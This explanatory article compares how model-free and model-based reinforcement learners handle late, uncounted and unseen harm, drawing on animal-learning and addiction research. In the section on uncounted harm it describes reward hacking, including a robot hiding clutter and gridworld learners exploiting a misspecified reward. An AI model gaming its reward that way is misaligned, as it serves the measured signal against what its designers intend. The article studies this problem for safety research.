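# Why wrong reward signals persist in model-free and model-based reinforcement learning

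## How a reward learner works and how its reward can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, and AI companies use the same method to teach language models mathematics and coding.

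A reward can come from a few lines of code, a sensor, a human rater or another trained program. Any of these can assign an action the wrong value, most easily when the harm is delayed or hidden. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs but rewards the robot for keeping visible clutter low. The robot may then hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. A learner like this can repeat its mistake indefinitely, and researchers disagree about whether a fuller model of the world would let it detect the mistake and stop.

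### States, actions and value

Reinforcement learning is usually described in terms of a learner and an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state, the learner takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. For a robot putting away a mug, the state might include where the robot is and what it is holding. The robot might receive a positive reward for getting the mug into the sink and a negative one for breaking it. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

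The *reward signal* is the number the learner receives after each step, and it is the only reward the learner observes. The *true reward* is the number it would receive if someone counted every good and harm at its real worth.

A reward covers a single step, while the *value* of an action is the total future reward the learner can expect from taking that action and then following its policy. For example, suppose a learner has two options. Option R gives a reward of +10, followed by five steps with a reward of −3 each. Option S gives a reward of +1, followed by five steps with a reward of 0. The total is 10 − 15 = −5 for R and 1 for S, so S is the better choice even though its first reward is nine points lower.

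Most algorithms do not add rewards up plainly. They multiply a reward that lies k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. One reason is mathematical, since a plain sum can be infinite in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.9 the value of R is

10 − 3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590) ≈ −1.06,

which is still below the 1 that S is worth, and the learner rejects R. With γ = 0.5 the bracket shrinks to about 0.97, R comes out at about 7.09, and the learner takes it. The switch happens at a discount of roughly 0.83.

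Whether choosing R at a discount of 0.5 is a mistake depends on what the discount is for. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, point out that researchers traditionally treated it as part of the task. If whoever set the task cares half as much about each step as about the one before, 7.09 is the right answer. In more recent work, engineers often care about the undiscounted total but tune the discount because training becomes unstable without it. The last of the five harms then counts as −0.09 in the sum when it should count as −3. The learner's arithmetic and predictions are correct, but the values it adds up are wrong. This is a *specification error*, a difference between the reward signal (here, the signal as the discount weights it) and the true reward.

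There is always some critical value of the discount γ above which the best policy for the discounted sum is also best for the plain total. Tessler and Mannor give a minimal case where one route gives a reward of 0.5 twice and the other gives 0 and then 2. The second route has the higher total, 2 compared with 1, but a learner picks it only if γ is above one third. They also trained a learner on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until it reaches the goal, except that steps in a puddle in the middle give −0.5. The critical discount there is about 0.7. Below it, the learner stayed in the puddle and collected a total of −11, when walking to the goal would have given −6.5.

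These discounts are low by current standards. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021) gives 0.99 as the most common choice in many simulated robot-control tasks, and notes that in most applications the real objective is the undiscounted sum. With a discount of 0.99, the learner chooses correctly in the R and S example, because five steps is a short delay. But if R's whole penalty of −15 came at once, 51 or more steps after the choice, the same learner would pick R. The distortion depends on how late the harm comes, and 51 steps pass quickly for a robot that acts several times a second.

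Setting γ to 1 has drawbacks. On a simulated hopping robot, Tessler and Mannor found that performance was best at 0.99, because lower values made the learner give too little weight to later rewards and higher values made training too noisy. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a short horizon can also give a better policy than the true horizon when the learner estimates its model from limited data.

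### Learning values and learning a model

So far, someone who knows the whole example has supplied the values. A learner has to find them itself, and there are two broad ways to do that.

A *model-free learner* stores a value for each action in each state and corrects it from experience, without ever predicting what will happen. The best-known algorithm of this type is Q-learning. After each step it makes this change:

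Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the learner was in, a is the action it took, and Q(s, a) is its current estimate of that action's value. The reward it received is r, and s′ is the state it landed in. max Q(s′, a′) is its highest estimate for any action a′ available in s′. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The square bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, which combines one real reward with a stored guess about everything after it. The method is called one-step learning because it relies on that stored guess.

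A *model-based learner* learns how the environment works and calculates values from that. It keeps two things: an estimate T̂(s, a, s′) of how likely action a in state s is to lead to state s′, and an estimate r̂(s, a, s′) of the reward on the way. Together these are its *world model*. When it has to choose, it plans:

Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s, a, s′) × [ r̂(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum covers every state that might come next, and the learner repeats the calculation for each of those states and the states after them, as far ahead as it plans. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) writes both equations without a discount and illustrates the difference between the two kinds of learner with a drive to work. A model-based learner has learned that turning left here leads to Cedar Street and that Cedar Street is the fastest way, while a model-free learner has learned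 only that turning left here is good. Morris and Cushman add that the line between the two is not always sharp, since even Q-learning uses the value of the next state. Psychologists use the same two equations to describe planning and habit in people and other animals.

A world model is more complete when it covers more of the states, variables and consequences that matter. Its completeness is separate from how many steps ahead the learner plans with it. A complete model of the fork contains all five of R's harms, but a learner that planned only three steps ahead would still value R at 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 and choose it over S.

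### Late harm

We now run a Q-learner on the fork. We set γ = 1, so future rewards are not discounted, and start every estimate at 0. To keep the numbers simple, we also set α = 1, so each new estimate replaces the old one.

The first time the learner takes R, it receives 10 and lands in a state that it still values at 0, so it records a value of 10 for R. The five penalties then arrive, but the learner records each one only at the step where it occurs, so R's value stays at 10. On the second try, the learner values the state after R at −3, and R's value drops to 7. Each visit carries the effect of the penalties back by only one step, so R's value keeps dropping by 3 with each try, to 4, 1, −2 and, on the sixth, −5. Even if the learner already knows that S is worth 1, it takes R four times before R's value falls to match.

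A learning rate of 1 is also unrealistically fast. With the more usual rate of 0.1, the estimate for R first climbs to nearly 6 after about fourteen tries, and it falls below 1 only on the forty-second. For most of that time, the learner keeps repeating a choice that loses it five points every time.

This is *late harm*, meaning harm that the reward signal counts only some steps after the action that caused it. The reward signal is correct throughout, but late harm produces an *estimation error*, a difference between the reward the learner expects from an action and the reward that would follow. That difference is 15 points after the first try and zero after the sixth.

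Other learners reach the correct value for R, −5, sooner. One that waits until the end of the episode and credits R with all the reward that followed reaches it after one try at the same learning rate. A model-based learner that plans far enough ahead also needs only one try, because it learns all six transitions in one trip along R's path and can add up their rewards the next time it reaches the fork.

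In general, experience wears estimation errors down. Q-learning's estimates provably approach the best achievable values, provided that the learner stores a separate value for every action in every state, lowers its learning rate in a suitable way and keeps trying everything. For planners, Tessler and Mannor adapt an older result that ties the error in value to the error in the model. If no estimated transition probability is off by more than ε, then the value of a policy is off by at most

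γ × (1 − γᵀ) × r_max × ε / (2 × (1 − γ)²),

where T is the length of an episode and r_max the largest reward. The bound is a worst case and often a loose one, but it goes to zero as ε does, so a better model means better estimates. It also takes the reward as given. Nothing in the formula refers to whether r is the right reward to be adding up.

The proviso about trying everything matters because an error that makes an action look too bad can last forever, whereas one that makes an action look too good tends to be corrected when the learner takes the action and observes the result. If a few unlucky early trials had left S with an estimate of −8, a learner that always took the action with the highest estimate would settle on R at −5 and never correct its estimate of S. Planning does not remove this problem. In a standard demonstration, a planning learner has found the way round the left end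 of a barrier in a maze, and after 3,000 steps the experimenters open a shorter way on the right. The learner never finds the shortcut because its world model doesn't include it, and more planning only makes a step to the right less likely. A variant with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time did find the shortcut.

### Uncounted harm

In the second version of the fork, the same five harms follow R, but the learner receives no −3 for any of them, perhaps because they fall on somebody whose losses nobody measures. The reward signal after R is 10 and then five zeros.

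Every learner described so far now gives R a value of 10. Q-learning adds the reward of 10 to an estimated future value of 0. A learner that credits whole episodes gets a total reward of 10 from each one. A model-based learner may predict the five harmful states perfectly, but its r̂ estimates the reward signal, which is 0 in those states, so planning also returns 10. The estimation error is zero because the learner will receive exactly 10, but the specification error is 15. A reward with a specification error is *misspecified*, and the harm it leaves out is *uncounted harm*.

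*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the gap Δ(s, a) as the reward the learner trains on minus the true reward, and measures a policy's misalignment by the average size of the gap over the states and actions that policy visits. In the fork example, the gap is 3 on each of the five steps after R and 0 everywhere else. A policy that always takes S therefore scores 0, one that chooses between S and R with equal probability scores 1.25, and one that always takes R scores 2.5. A learner that starts by choosing at random and learns to always take R, because that earns more of the reward it trains on, doubles its misalignment without any change in the reward. *Reward hacking* is gaining more of the reward signal through behaviour that lowers the true reward.

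Experiments on wrong rewards need tasks in which the researchers know the true reward and the learner does not. Later work has followed the design of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small grid-based test environments. Each environment has a reward function, which the learner observes, and a performance function, which is hidden from the learner and scores what the designers actually want. The suite calls an environment a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of these environments. In one, a box blocks the direct way to the goal, and pushing it into a corner is irreversible and carries a penalty that appears only in the hidden score. In another, an item on the direct path adds 5 to the visible reward and then makes 90% of the learner's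 later actions random. The hidden score subtracts that 5. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in gridworlds of the same type and records both observed and hidden reward wherever the two can differ.

The box in the corner is another example of a wrong reward signal R. The agent receives a visible reward for getting past the box, but doing so also causes harm that R leaves out.

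### Unseen harm

The third version restores the five penalties of −3 to the reward signal and changes what the learner can observe. The steps after R now look exactly like the steps after S, although only one of the two paths has the penalties.

A one-step learner indexes its estimates by what it observes, so it holds a single set of values for both corridors. If V is the estimated value of entering a corridor, the estimates are 10 + V for R and 1 + V for S, so R leads by 9 whatever V is. If the learner tries the options equally often, V settles at the average of −15 and 0, which is −7.5, and the estimates are 2.5 for R and −6.5 for S. If it always takes R, V falls to −15. Its estimate for R is then −5, which is accurate, but its estimate for S is −14, because the harm that follows R is counted against S too. The learner therefore keeps taking R.

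This is *unseen harm*, meaning harm tied to a state that the learner's observations do not distinguish from a harmless one. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan analysed the same structure in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. In their example, the learner can tell two situations apart, but both lead, with no immediate payoff, to states that look alike. A payoff of 2 then follows from one of these states and 0 from the other. Any one-step method gives the two situations the same value. Methods that blend in predictions over several steps rank them correctly but still miss the exact values. In tasks that end, averaging the payoffs of whole episodes gets the values right. On the fork, that method gives R a value of −5 and S a value of 1, so the learner takes S.

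This is an estimation error, since the reward signal does include every −3, but more experience does not correct it. Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning still converges under these conditions if it keeps exploring by a fixed rule, but it converges to values averaged over the states it cannot tell apart.

Planning doesn't help either if the world model is built from the same observations. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the colour of the first square shows which way to turn at the far end. A model that treats the current observation as the whole state predicts that turning up at the junction reaches the goal half the time, when in fact the colour of the first square determines whether it does. On the fork, such a model would predict the same average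 penalty in both corridors, and planning with it would reproduce the lead of 9.

The loss from not seeing the state can be arbitrarily large. Singh and colleagues give an example with two states that look the same and two actions. In each state, a different action gives a reward of M and moves the learner to the other state, while the wrong action gives −M and leaves it where it is. A learner that could see the state would receive M at every step. One that sees only the shared observation, and always responds to it with the same action, receives M at most once and then −M at every step after that. Choosing at random would break even on average. Alternating the two actions would do almost as well as seeing the state, but the learner would have to remember its last action.

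### Detecting an error and correcting it

A learner can detect that an estimate or a reward is wrong without behaving any better as a result. Allen and colleagues treat detection and improvement separately for unseen harm. Their test compares two estimates of the same value, one from one-step learning and one from the rewards of whole episodes. They prove that the difference between them, called the λ-discrepancy, is zero whenever the observations contain everything needed for prediction. In a broad class of environments where something is hidden, it is almost always above zero. The learner does not need to know what the hidden states are.

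Applied to R in the three versions of the fork, with no discount, the comparison comes out as follows.

| Version | One-step estimate | Whole-episode estimate | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late harm, after enough tries | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Uncounted harm | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Unseen harm, R and S tried equally often | 2.5 | −5 | −5 |

With unseen harm the gap is 7.5, and the learner can compute it from its own experience as long as it keeps trying S now and then. A learner that only ever took R would get −5 from both methods and find no gap. The gap shows that the observations leave something out, but not what, and it doesn't by itself change what the learner does. To correct the problem, Allen and colleagues add memory and adjust what it stores to make the gap smaller. On the fork, remembering which option was taken would be enough, since the two corridors would then have separate values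 and one-step learning would arrive at −5 and 1. On larger tasks they trained a learner with two value networks and penalised the difference between them. It often did significantly better than the same learner with one network, and never did worse.

When the reward signal omits a harm, the two estimates agree, and both are wrong by 15. Comparing them cannot reveal the error because both come from the same signal. Detecting a specification error takes information from outside that signal, such as the hidden score in a gridworld or a person who sees what happened after R. Here too, detecting the error does not correct it. Even if a bystander knows exactly how much harm R does, the learner's estimate will stay at 10 until someone changes the reward or the learner has some other reason to depart from it.

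More experience and better models can therefore shrink estimation errors, though unseen harm also calls for memory or a different way of assigning credit. It is much less clear whether they can help with specification errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* assumes that the true reward is not directly accessible in practice, which would seem to leave a learner with nothing to correct towards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* acknowledges that specification problems can seem unfair, because they score the learner on a function it does not observe, but argues that some algorithms let a learner find the right solution even when its initial reward is misspecified. A world model that predicts the five harmful steps after R might give such an algorithm useful information, but it might equally be used only to reach the 10 points more reliably.

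## The view that planning with a world model corrects the errors of habit

Psychologists who study animal learning have long been interested in late harm. Since the early 1980s, the Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues have distinguished habits, which a situation triggers directly, from goal-directed actions, which an animal takes because it expects a particular result and wants it. In reinforcement learning terms, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) attributes habits to stored values of the kind Q-learning keeps, and goal-directed actions to planning with a world model.

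On this view, a model-free learner repeats a mistake because its stored value for the action is out of date, and only more experience of that action will change it. A planner changes its choice as soon as its model changes, so it needs less experience and can respond to new information about a consequence without experiencing that consequence again.

### Stored values and plans on the fork

The late-harm version of the fork shows both advantages. Option R gives +10 and then five penalties of −3, for a total of −5, while option S is worth 1. A Q-learner with no discount starts its estimates at 0 and has a learning rate of 0.5, so each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The target for R is 10 plus the current estimate for the first harmful state.

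| Try of R | Estimate for the first harmful state | Target for R | New estimate for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 8.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | −3 | 7 | 6.88 |
| 4 | −4.5 | 5.5 | 6.19 |
| 5 | −6 | 4 | 5.09 |
| 8 | −10.29 | −0.29 | 1.07 |
| 9 | −11.45 | −1.45 | −0.19 |

The estimate for R keeps rising through the third try, even though the learner receives all five penalties each time. It doesn't fall below 1, the value of S, until the ninth try, and each of those nine tries earns the learner six points less than S would have. A planner that looks far enough ahead needs only one try to value R below S.

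The gap is wider when the consequences change after learning. Suppose R's corridor was harmless for a long time, so that both learners value R at 10, and then the five penalties appear. Each learner is placed at the start of the corridor, without having chosen R, and walks through. The planner revises its reward estimates for the five steps and values R at −5 the next time it reaches the fork. The Q-learner lowers its estimates for the corridor but leaves R at 10, because it updates R only when it takes R. Even if it walked the corridor a thousand times and learned that the first harmful state is worth −15, it would still choose R twice more, with its estimate for R falling to 2.5 and then to −1.25.

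### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have run a version of that second test, called outcome devaluation, on rats for more than forty years. In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. Next, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them ill after eating. The experimenter then returns the rats to the lever and counts their presses. No pellets arrive during this final test. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that the rats therefore can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, so any drop in pressing must come from what they learned in training.

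A stored value for pressing the lever is a single number that doesn't record which food it came from, so a rat that relies on it should press as often as before. A rat that plans should think of the pellet, which it no longer wants, and press less.

Extensive training can make rats less sensitive to devaluation of the food they work for. In Christopher Adams's 1982 experiments, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had earned 500 did not. Daw and colleagues describe two exceptions. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. The last action before the food, entering the tray, also seems to stay sensitive, though the evidence for this is thinner. In the experiment they reproduce, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of animals.

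Lesions in different brain regions disrupt the two kinds of control separately. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, learn the task about normally but never form the habit, so they still respond to devaluation after overtraining. After damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex and several connected regions, even moderately trained rats ignore the devaluation. This pattern is hard to explain with a single learning system that gets more rigid with practice.

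Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain chooses between planning and stored values by using whichever gives the more certain estimate. In their simulation, each system kept a probability distribution over the value of each action, and the system with the smaller variance controlled the choice. Planning had the smaller variance early in training because each new observation immediately changed its estimates for every action that could lead to the observed state. Stored values took longer to settle but took little computation to look up, while each step of planning added some noise. After enough training, stored values controlled the lever press, which is one step further from the food, while planning still controlled entering the tray. With two actions and two foods, the simulated animal had less experience of each, and planning kept control of both steps.

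The simulation reproduced the whole pattern, although Daw and colleagues were trying to match its general shape rather than the numbers. The effect of overtraining has also been harder to find in people. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, notes a failure to replicate it in humans and points out that rats, too, generally form such habits only when they have one lever to press. The devaluation experiments do establish that an animal can go on working for something it no longer wants, but it is less clear how often this happens outside a cage with one lever.

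### The two-step task

The most common test in people is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. It uses a long series of small gambles instead of devaluation. On each trial, the participant first chooses between two pictures. One leads to a second pair of pictures, B, 70% of the time and otherwise to a third pair, C. The other picture has the reverse odds. The participant then picks a picture from the pair that comes up and may win money. The chance of winning with each of these pictures drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning.

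The informative trials are those on which a participant reaches a pair by its rare route and wins. Suppose that the first picture usually leads to B but this time leads to C, where the participant wins. A model-free learner credits the first picture and is more likely to choose it again. A planner concludes that C is a good place to be, and therefore chooses the *other* picture, which leads to C more often. If the best option in C now pays off 70% of the time and the best in B 40%, the values are

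first picture: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49
second picture: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61.

People show a mixture of the two patterns. They tend to repeat a first choice that was followed by a win, and they also take into account whether the route was common or rare.

Planning hardly increases reward on this task, although it should. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated learners ranging from purely model-free to purely model-based over 201 trials, repeated this 1,000 times, and varied how fast the learners learned and how randomly they chose. More planning did not noticeably increase reward anywhere in the range they tested. Two later versions of the task had much the same problem.

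The sums above partly explain why. Switching to the better picture raises the chance of reaching the better pair by 40 percentage points, so it raises the chance of winning by 0.4 times the difference between the pairs' best options. That difference is at most 50 points, which caps the benefit at 20 points, and with slowly drifting odds it is usually much smaller. Kool and colleagues identified five such features of the task that make the planner less accurate or its choices less important. They then designed a task in which planning did increase reward, and people planned more on it without being told to. The original task is therefore a good measure of whether someone plans, but it gives little support to the claim that planning prevents serious mistakes, a claim that rests mainly on devaluation.

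### Revising stored values after the event

A learner can combine the two methods by using its world model after it acts to correct its stored values. In an architecture called Dyna, the learner replays remembered or imagined steps between real ones and applies the ordinary Q-learning update to each. On the fork, a Dyna learner that has taken R once can replay the trip eight times in its model. Its stored estimate then follows the values in the table above down to −0.19, without the learner having to choose R again. Decisions remain quick because the learner has already updated its values by the time it has to choose.

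Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, looked for something similar in people. They changed the two-step task so that the first choice was between two coloured shapes. Only the colour affected which pair came next, and participants knew this. At the end of each trial, participants rated how likely one of the shapes was to be rewarding. The correct answer was always that the shape made no difference, so any change in the ratings came from value wrongly assigned to the shape.

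Among the 26 people in the analysis, winning raised the rating of the shape they had chosen, and the effect also depended on the route. The model-free pattern accounted for 8.8 percentage points in the ratings (standard error 2.3) and the model-based pattern for 5.5 (standard error 2.0). The best description of the changes was an error signal that compared the reward with the value of the colour that usually led to that outcome, whether or not the participant had picked it. Doody and colleagues compare this with taking an umbrella out on a summer's day and being caught in heavy rain. Someone with a model of the seasons knows that the rain was a fluke, and becomes more inclined to carry an umbrella in winter.

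The evidence is limited because the changes in participants' ratings did not carry over to their choices, and the winning error signal had only a modest statistical advantage over the best purely model-free one. A second group of 21 people did the same task without being told that colour was what mattered. Their choices showed no model-based pattern and their ratings showed almost none (0.2 points, with a standard error of 2.4), whereas the model-free pattern rose to 16.7 points. Many of them had made up elaborate rules about the shapes. Planning after the event can therefore revise a stored value, but it moves that value towards whatever the model predicts, even when the model is wrong, as it was for these participants.

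### Redish's model of addiction

Addiction looks like the clearest case of a learner that keeps making the same mistake, and Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), gave the best-known account of it as a fault in stored values. It starts from the finding that dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected reward, but stop responding to the reward once a cue reliably predicts it. Many neuroscientists take this burst of dopamine to be the brain's version of the bracket in the Q-learning update, the difference between what the animal expected and what it got. Redish calls this difference δ (delta). When an animal moves from state S to state S′,

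δ = γᵈ × [R(S′) + V(S′)] − V(S)

V(S) ← V(S) + η × δ

Here R(S′) is the reward on arrival, V is the stored value of a state, d is the time the animal spent in S, and η is the learning rate. With an ordinary reward such as food, V(S) grows until it equals the value of what follows, at which point δ is zero and learning stops.

Cocaine raises dopamine by acting directly on the brain, whatever the animal expected. Redish represents this by an extra term D, which no amount of learning can cancel:

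δ = max{ γᵈ × [R(S′) + V(S′)] − V(S) + D(S′), D(S′) }

The second entry in the braces matters most because it keeps δ from ever falling below D. If D were only added to the reward, the stored value would rise a little higher than usual and then stop, as it does for a slightly bigger meal.

In Redish's simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. If nothing else follows the drug, there is no discounting, and η is 0.1, the stored value of the state before the drug climbs towards 1 much as it would for food. Without the floor, it would settle at 1.025. With the floor, every dose after the value has passed 1 still produces an error of 0.025 and adds 0.0025 to the value. Another 400 doses take it to 2, and 400 more take it to 3, although each dose is only as rewarding as the first. This estimation error grows with experience, which would normally shrink it. A planner whose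 world model recorded the drug's reward as 1 would still value the drug at 1 after any number of doses.

The model explains several features of addiction. The ordinary reward drives early drug use, and compulsion develops slowly as the small extra term accumulates. Simulated users still respond to alternative rewards, but heavier users need larger ones, which fits the partial success of treatments that give people vouchers for staying off drugs. Higher prices also reduce drug use less than they reduce demand for natural rewards, with slopes of −0.8 for the drug and −1.5 for the natural reward in the simulation. Redish could also point to rats that had learned to associate a light and sound with cocaine. Both the signal and the drug raised their dopamine, whereas with a natural reward only the signal should do so after training.

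Redish thought it very unlikely that the value really grows without limit, since the body adapts to a drug. When he made dopamine 1% less effective with every dose, all the values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was similar.

Animals that have learned that a tone predicts food learn little about a light that later appears with the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise and δ is near zero. Psychologists call this blocking. If cocaine always produces a positive δ, animals should learn about the light even when the tone already predicts cocaine. Panlilio and colleagues (2007) tested this in rats and found that blocking still occurred. This result is hard to reconcile with an error that learning cannot cancel, at least in the simple form Redish gave it.

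The evidence on other drugs is less consistent. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* reports that blocking failed in animals that responded strongly to nicotine, which suggests the prediction may hold for some individuals and some drugs. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises Redish's equations so that long exposure to the drug raises the baseline against which the brain measures every reward. The revised model predicts blocking with cocaine and is also consistent with animals continuing to seek the drug when punished.

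In *The utility of a latent-cause framework for understanding addiction phenomena*, Pisupati, Langdon and colleagues (2024) criticize models of this type more broadly, arguing that a single stored number cannot explain a craving for one particular drug or relapse after long abstinence. If unlearning were simply learning in reverse, months without reward should lower the value for good. They propose instead that people sort their experience into situations and learn about each one separately. Someone who stops using a drug may form new expectations for the new situation, leaving the old ones intact until something brings the old situation back to mind. A wrong value can then survive much contrary evidence, because that evidence changes only the new expectations.

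### Drug seeking as planned choice

Hogarth disputes the idea that addiction is mainly habit. He argues that addicted people usually plan to get the drug because they expect it to be worth having, especially when they feel bad.

The main evidence comes from devaluation experiments on people. In several, smokers learned to choose between a response that earned tobacco and one that earned chocolate. The researchers then made tobacco less attractive by letting them smoke as much as they wanted, showing them health warnings or giving them a nasal spray of nicotine. All three immediately reduced how often the smokers chose tobacco in a test with no feedback, as one would expect of planners. Hogarth counts 11 published devaluation tests of whether drug users, or more dependent users, are more prone to habit, and eight of them found no such tendency.

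The other three tests supported the habit theory. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes research of this kind on 125 people, 72 of whom met the criteria for cocaine dependence. The users were more likely than the others to keep responding for outcomes that had lost their value. Hogarth explains the three positive results by noting that the users, or the more dependent ones, also had a poorer grasp of which response earned which outcome. Someone who never learned that a response leads to a certain picture won't know to stop making it when the picture becomes worthless, and so will appear to act from habit. Results from the two-step task are similarly mixed. Four of nine tests favoured the habit theory, and none of the nine checked whether participants had understood the task.

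The animal evidence for habit is stronger. In four experiments, rats learned one response for a drug and another for food, and devaluation reduced only the response for food. Hogarth replies that this insensitivity to devaluation generally appears only when rats have a single lever, while a person with an addiction has many other things to do. He also notes that the rats corrected themselves as soon as responding produced the devalued drug again. Since a drug user normally gets the drug, such a habit should not last long.

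That second reply works for changes the user can feel immediately, such as when a drug starts to cause nausea, but not for liver disease twenty years later, which the user cannot learn about from the next dose. The human experiments are also limited because they mostly test responses that people learned in the same session. A person may plan well in a new laboratory task and still walk to the same bar every evening out of habit. Even so, Hogarth's evidence shows that drug seeking is often planned, which is enough to cast doubt on the view that planning corrects the errors of habit.

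Planning can even make things worse, because a planner acts immediately on any change in expected value, up or down. In one experiment Hogarth reviews, smokers who had just smoked their fill went through a procedure that put them in either a good or a bad mood. Those in a good mood chose tobacco less often, as people usually do after smoking, but those who reported that their mood had worsened chose it more often than before. Similarly, rats increased their heroin seeking as soon as experimenters put them into withdrawal, before they had received any more heroin.

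A planner can also know about a future harm but give it little weight. According to an economic theory called rational addiction, users look ahead and still stay addicted, because quitting is unpleasant at first and its benefits come later. In *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014) reviewed 112 studies of how strongly people discount the future. Smokers discount future money moderately more than non-smokers, but how strongly people discount future *health* predicts their behaviour poorly. In one study, 85% of participants did not significantly discount a flu-like illness, and their answers about the illness were unrelated to whether they accepted a free flu vaccine. Story and colleagues conclude that discounting may help to start an unhealthy behaviour and that repetition then turns it into a habit, which cues can trigger even after the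 person's goals have changed. On that account, planning contributes to the mistake at first, and habit does so later.

### How animals revise what an outcome is worth

In every devaluation experiment, something other than planning first lowers the value of the outcome. The rat gets sick or full, and the food pellet becomes worth less to it. Planning then applies that lower value to pressing the lever that delivers the pellet.

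Even a planner may need to experience an outcome again before it acts on the outcome's new value. Balleine and Dickinson showed this in 1991 with rats that had pressed a lever for a sugar solution in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. In a later test, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again between the injection and the test. Similarly, fullness may not reduce a rat's work for a food until the rat has eaten that food while full. Dickinson and Balleine called this process incentive learning. On their account, the planner stores a value for each outcome, and the animal updates that value by experiencing the outcome while in its new state.

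Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the extra taste makes the planner's existing estimate more certain, so that the rat acts on that estimate rather than on the stored value. If they are right, rats with damage to the habit system should not need the extra taste, whereas the standard account implies that they would. The two accounts differ on what the rat knows before it tastes the solution again, but in both, the new value comes from experiencing the outcome.

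Taste aversion shows that an animal can learn from late harm. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues found that a rat will avoid a flavour after a single illness, even if the illness begins hours after it drank. Researchers now routinely use taste aversion to devalue a reward. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) did this in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, with thirsty rats that had learned to pull a chain and press a lever for sugar.

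A general-purpose reward learner could not easily do this. With a discount of 0.99 and one action per second, an illness two hours away has a weight of less than 10⁻³¹. Without a discount, a one-step learner would have to pass the penalty back through 7,200 steps, and would also assign it to everything else the rat did that afternoon. Rats avoid both problems because they are predisposed to connect nausea with flavours. Garcia and Koelling gave rats flavoured water and set off a light and a noise whenever the rats drank. Rats that later became ill avoided the flavour, while those given electric shocks avoided the light and noise.

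The tendency to link tastes with sickness is useful knowledge about the world, but it covers a narrow range of causes. People who catch a stomach bug after dinner can lose their taste for whatever they ate, even when they know the food was not to blame. The mechanism also depends on nausea, so an animal won't learn this way to avoid a sweet poison that damages an organ over many years without making the animal feel sick.

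The sweetness is a problem in itself. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*, define reward by what the body needs. Let H be the body's current level of some nutrient and D(H) its distance from the ideal level. If an outcome changes the level by K, the reward is the amount by which the distance shrinks:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

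If an animal is 10 units short of the ideal, a meal of 6 units leaves it 4 units short, so the reward is 10 − 4 = 6. If the animal is only 2 units short, the same meal overshoots the ideal by 4, so the reward is 2 − 4 = −2. The rule therefore explains why food loses value when an animal has eaten its fill.

But an animal has to learn from a meal before it finishes digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal replaces K with an estimate, K̂, based mainly on taste and smell. This would explain why food is a poor reward when it goes directly into the blood, even though it nourishes the animal equally well. It also means the reward signal can be wrong. If a calorie-free sweetener tastes like 6 units of sugar, the hungry animal receives a reward of 6 for something that doesn't nourish it. This is a specification error, and a planner that predicted the animal's rewards perfectly would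 still fetch the sweetener.

Animals can partly correct a misleading taste signal because the gut also detects nutrients. Rats come to prefer a flavour if experimenters infuse sugar into their stomachs whenever the rats drink it. The animal can therefore treat taste as an estimate of a food's nutrients and revise it using the later signal from the gut. This does not correct for harms that neither taste nor the gut detects.

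The same holds for the harm on the fork that the reward does not count. Even a planner with a perfect model values R at 10, because planning and habit both judge R only by reward. Daw and colleagues stress that the two pursue the same ends in their theory, and in the standard model of the two-step task both use the same reward estimates for the second choice.

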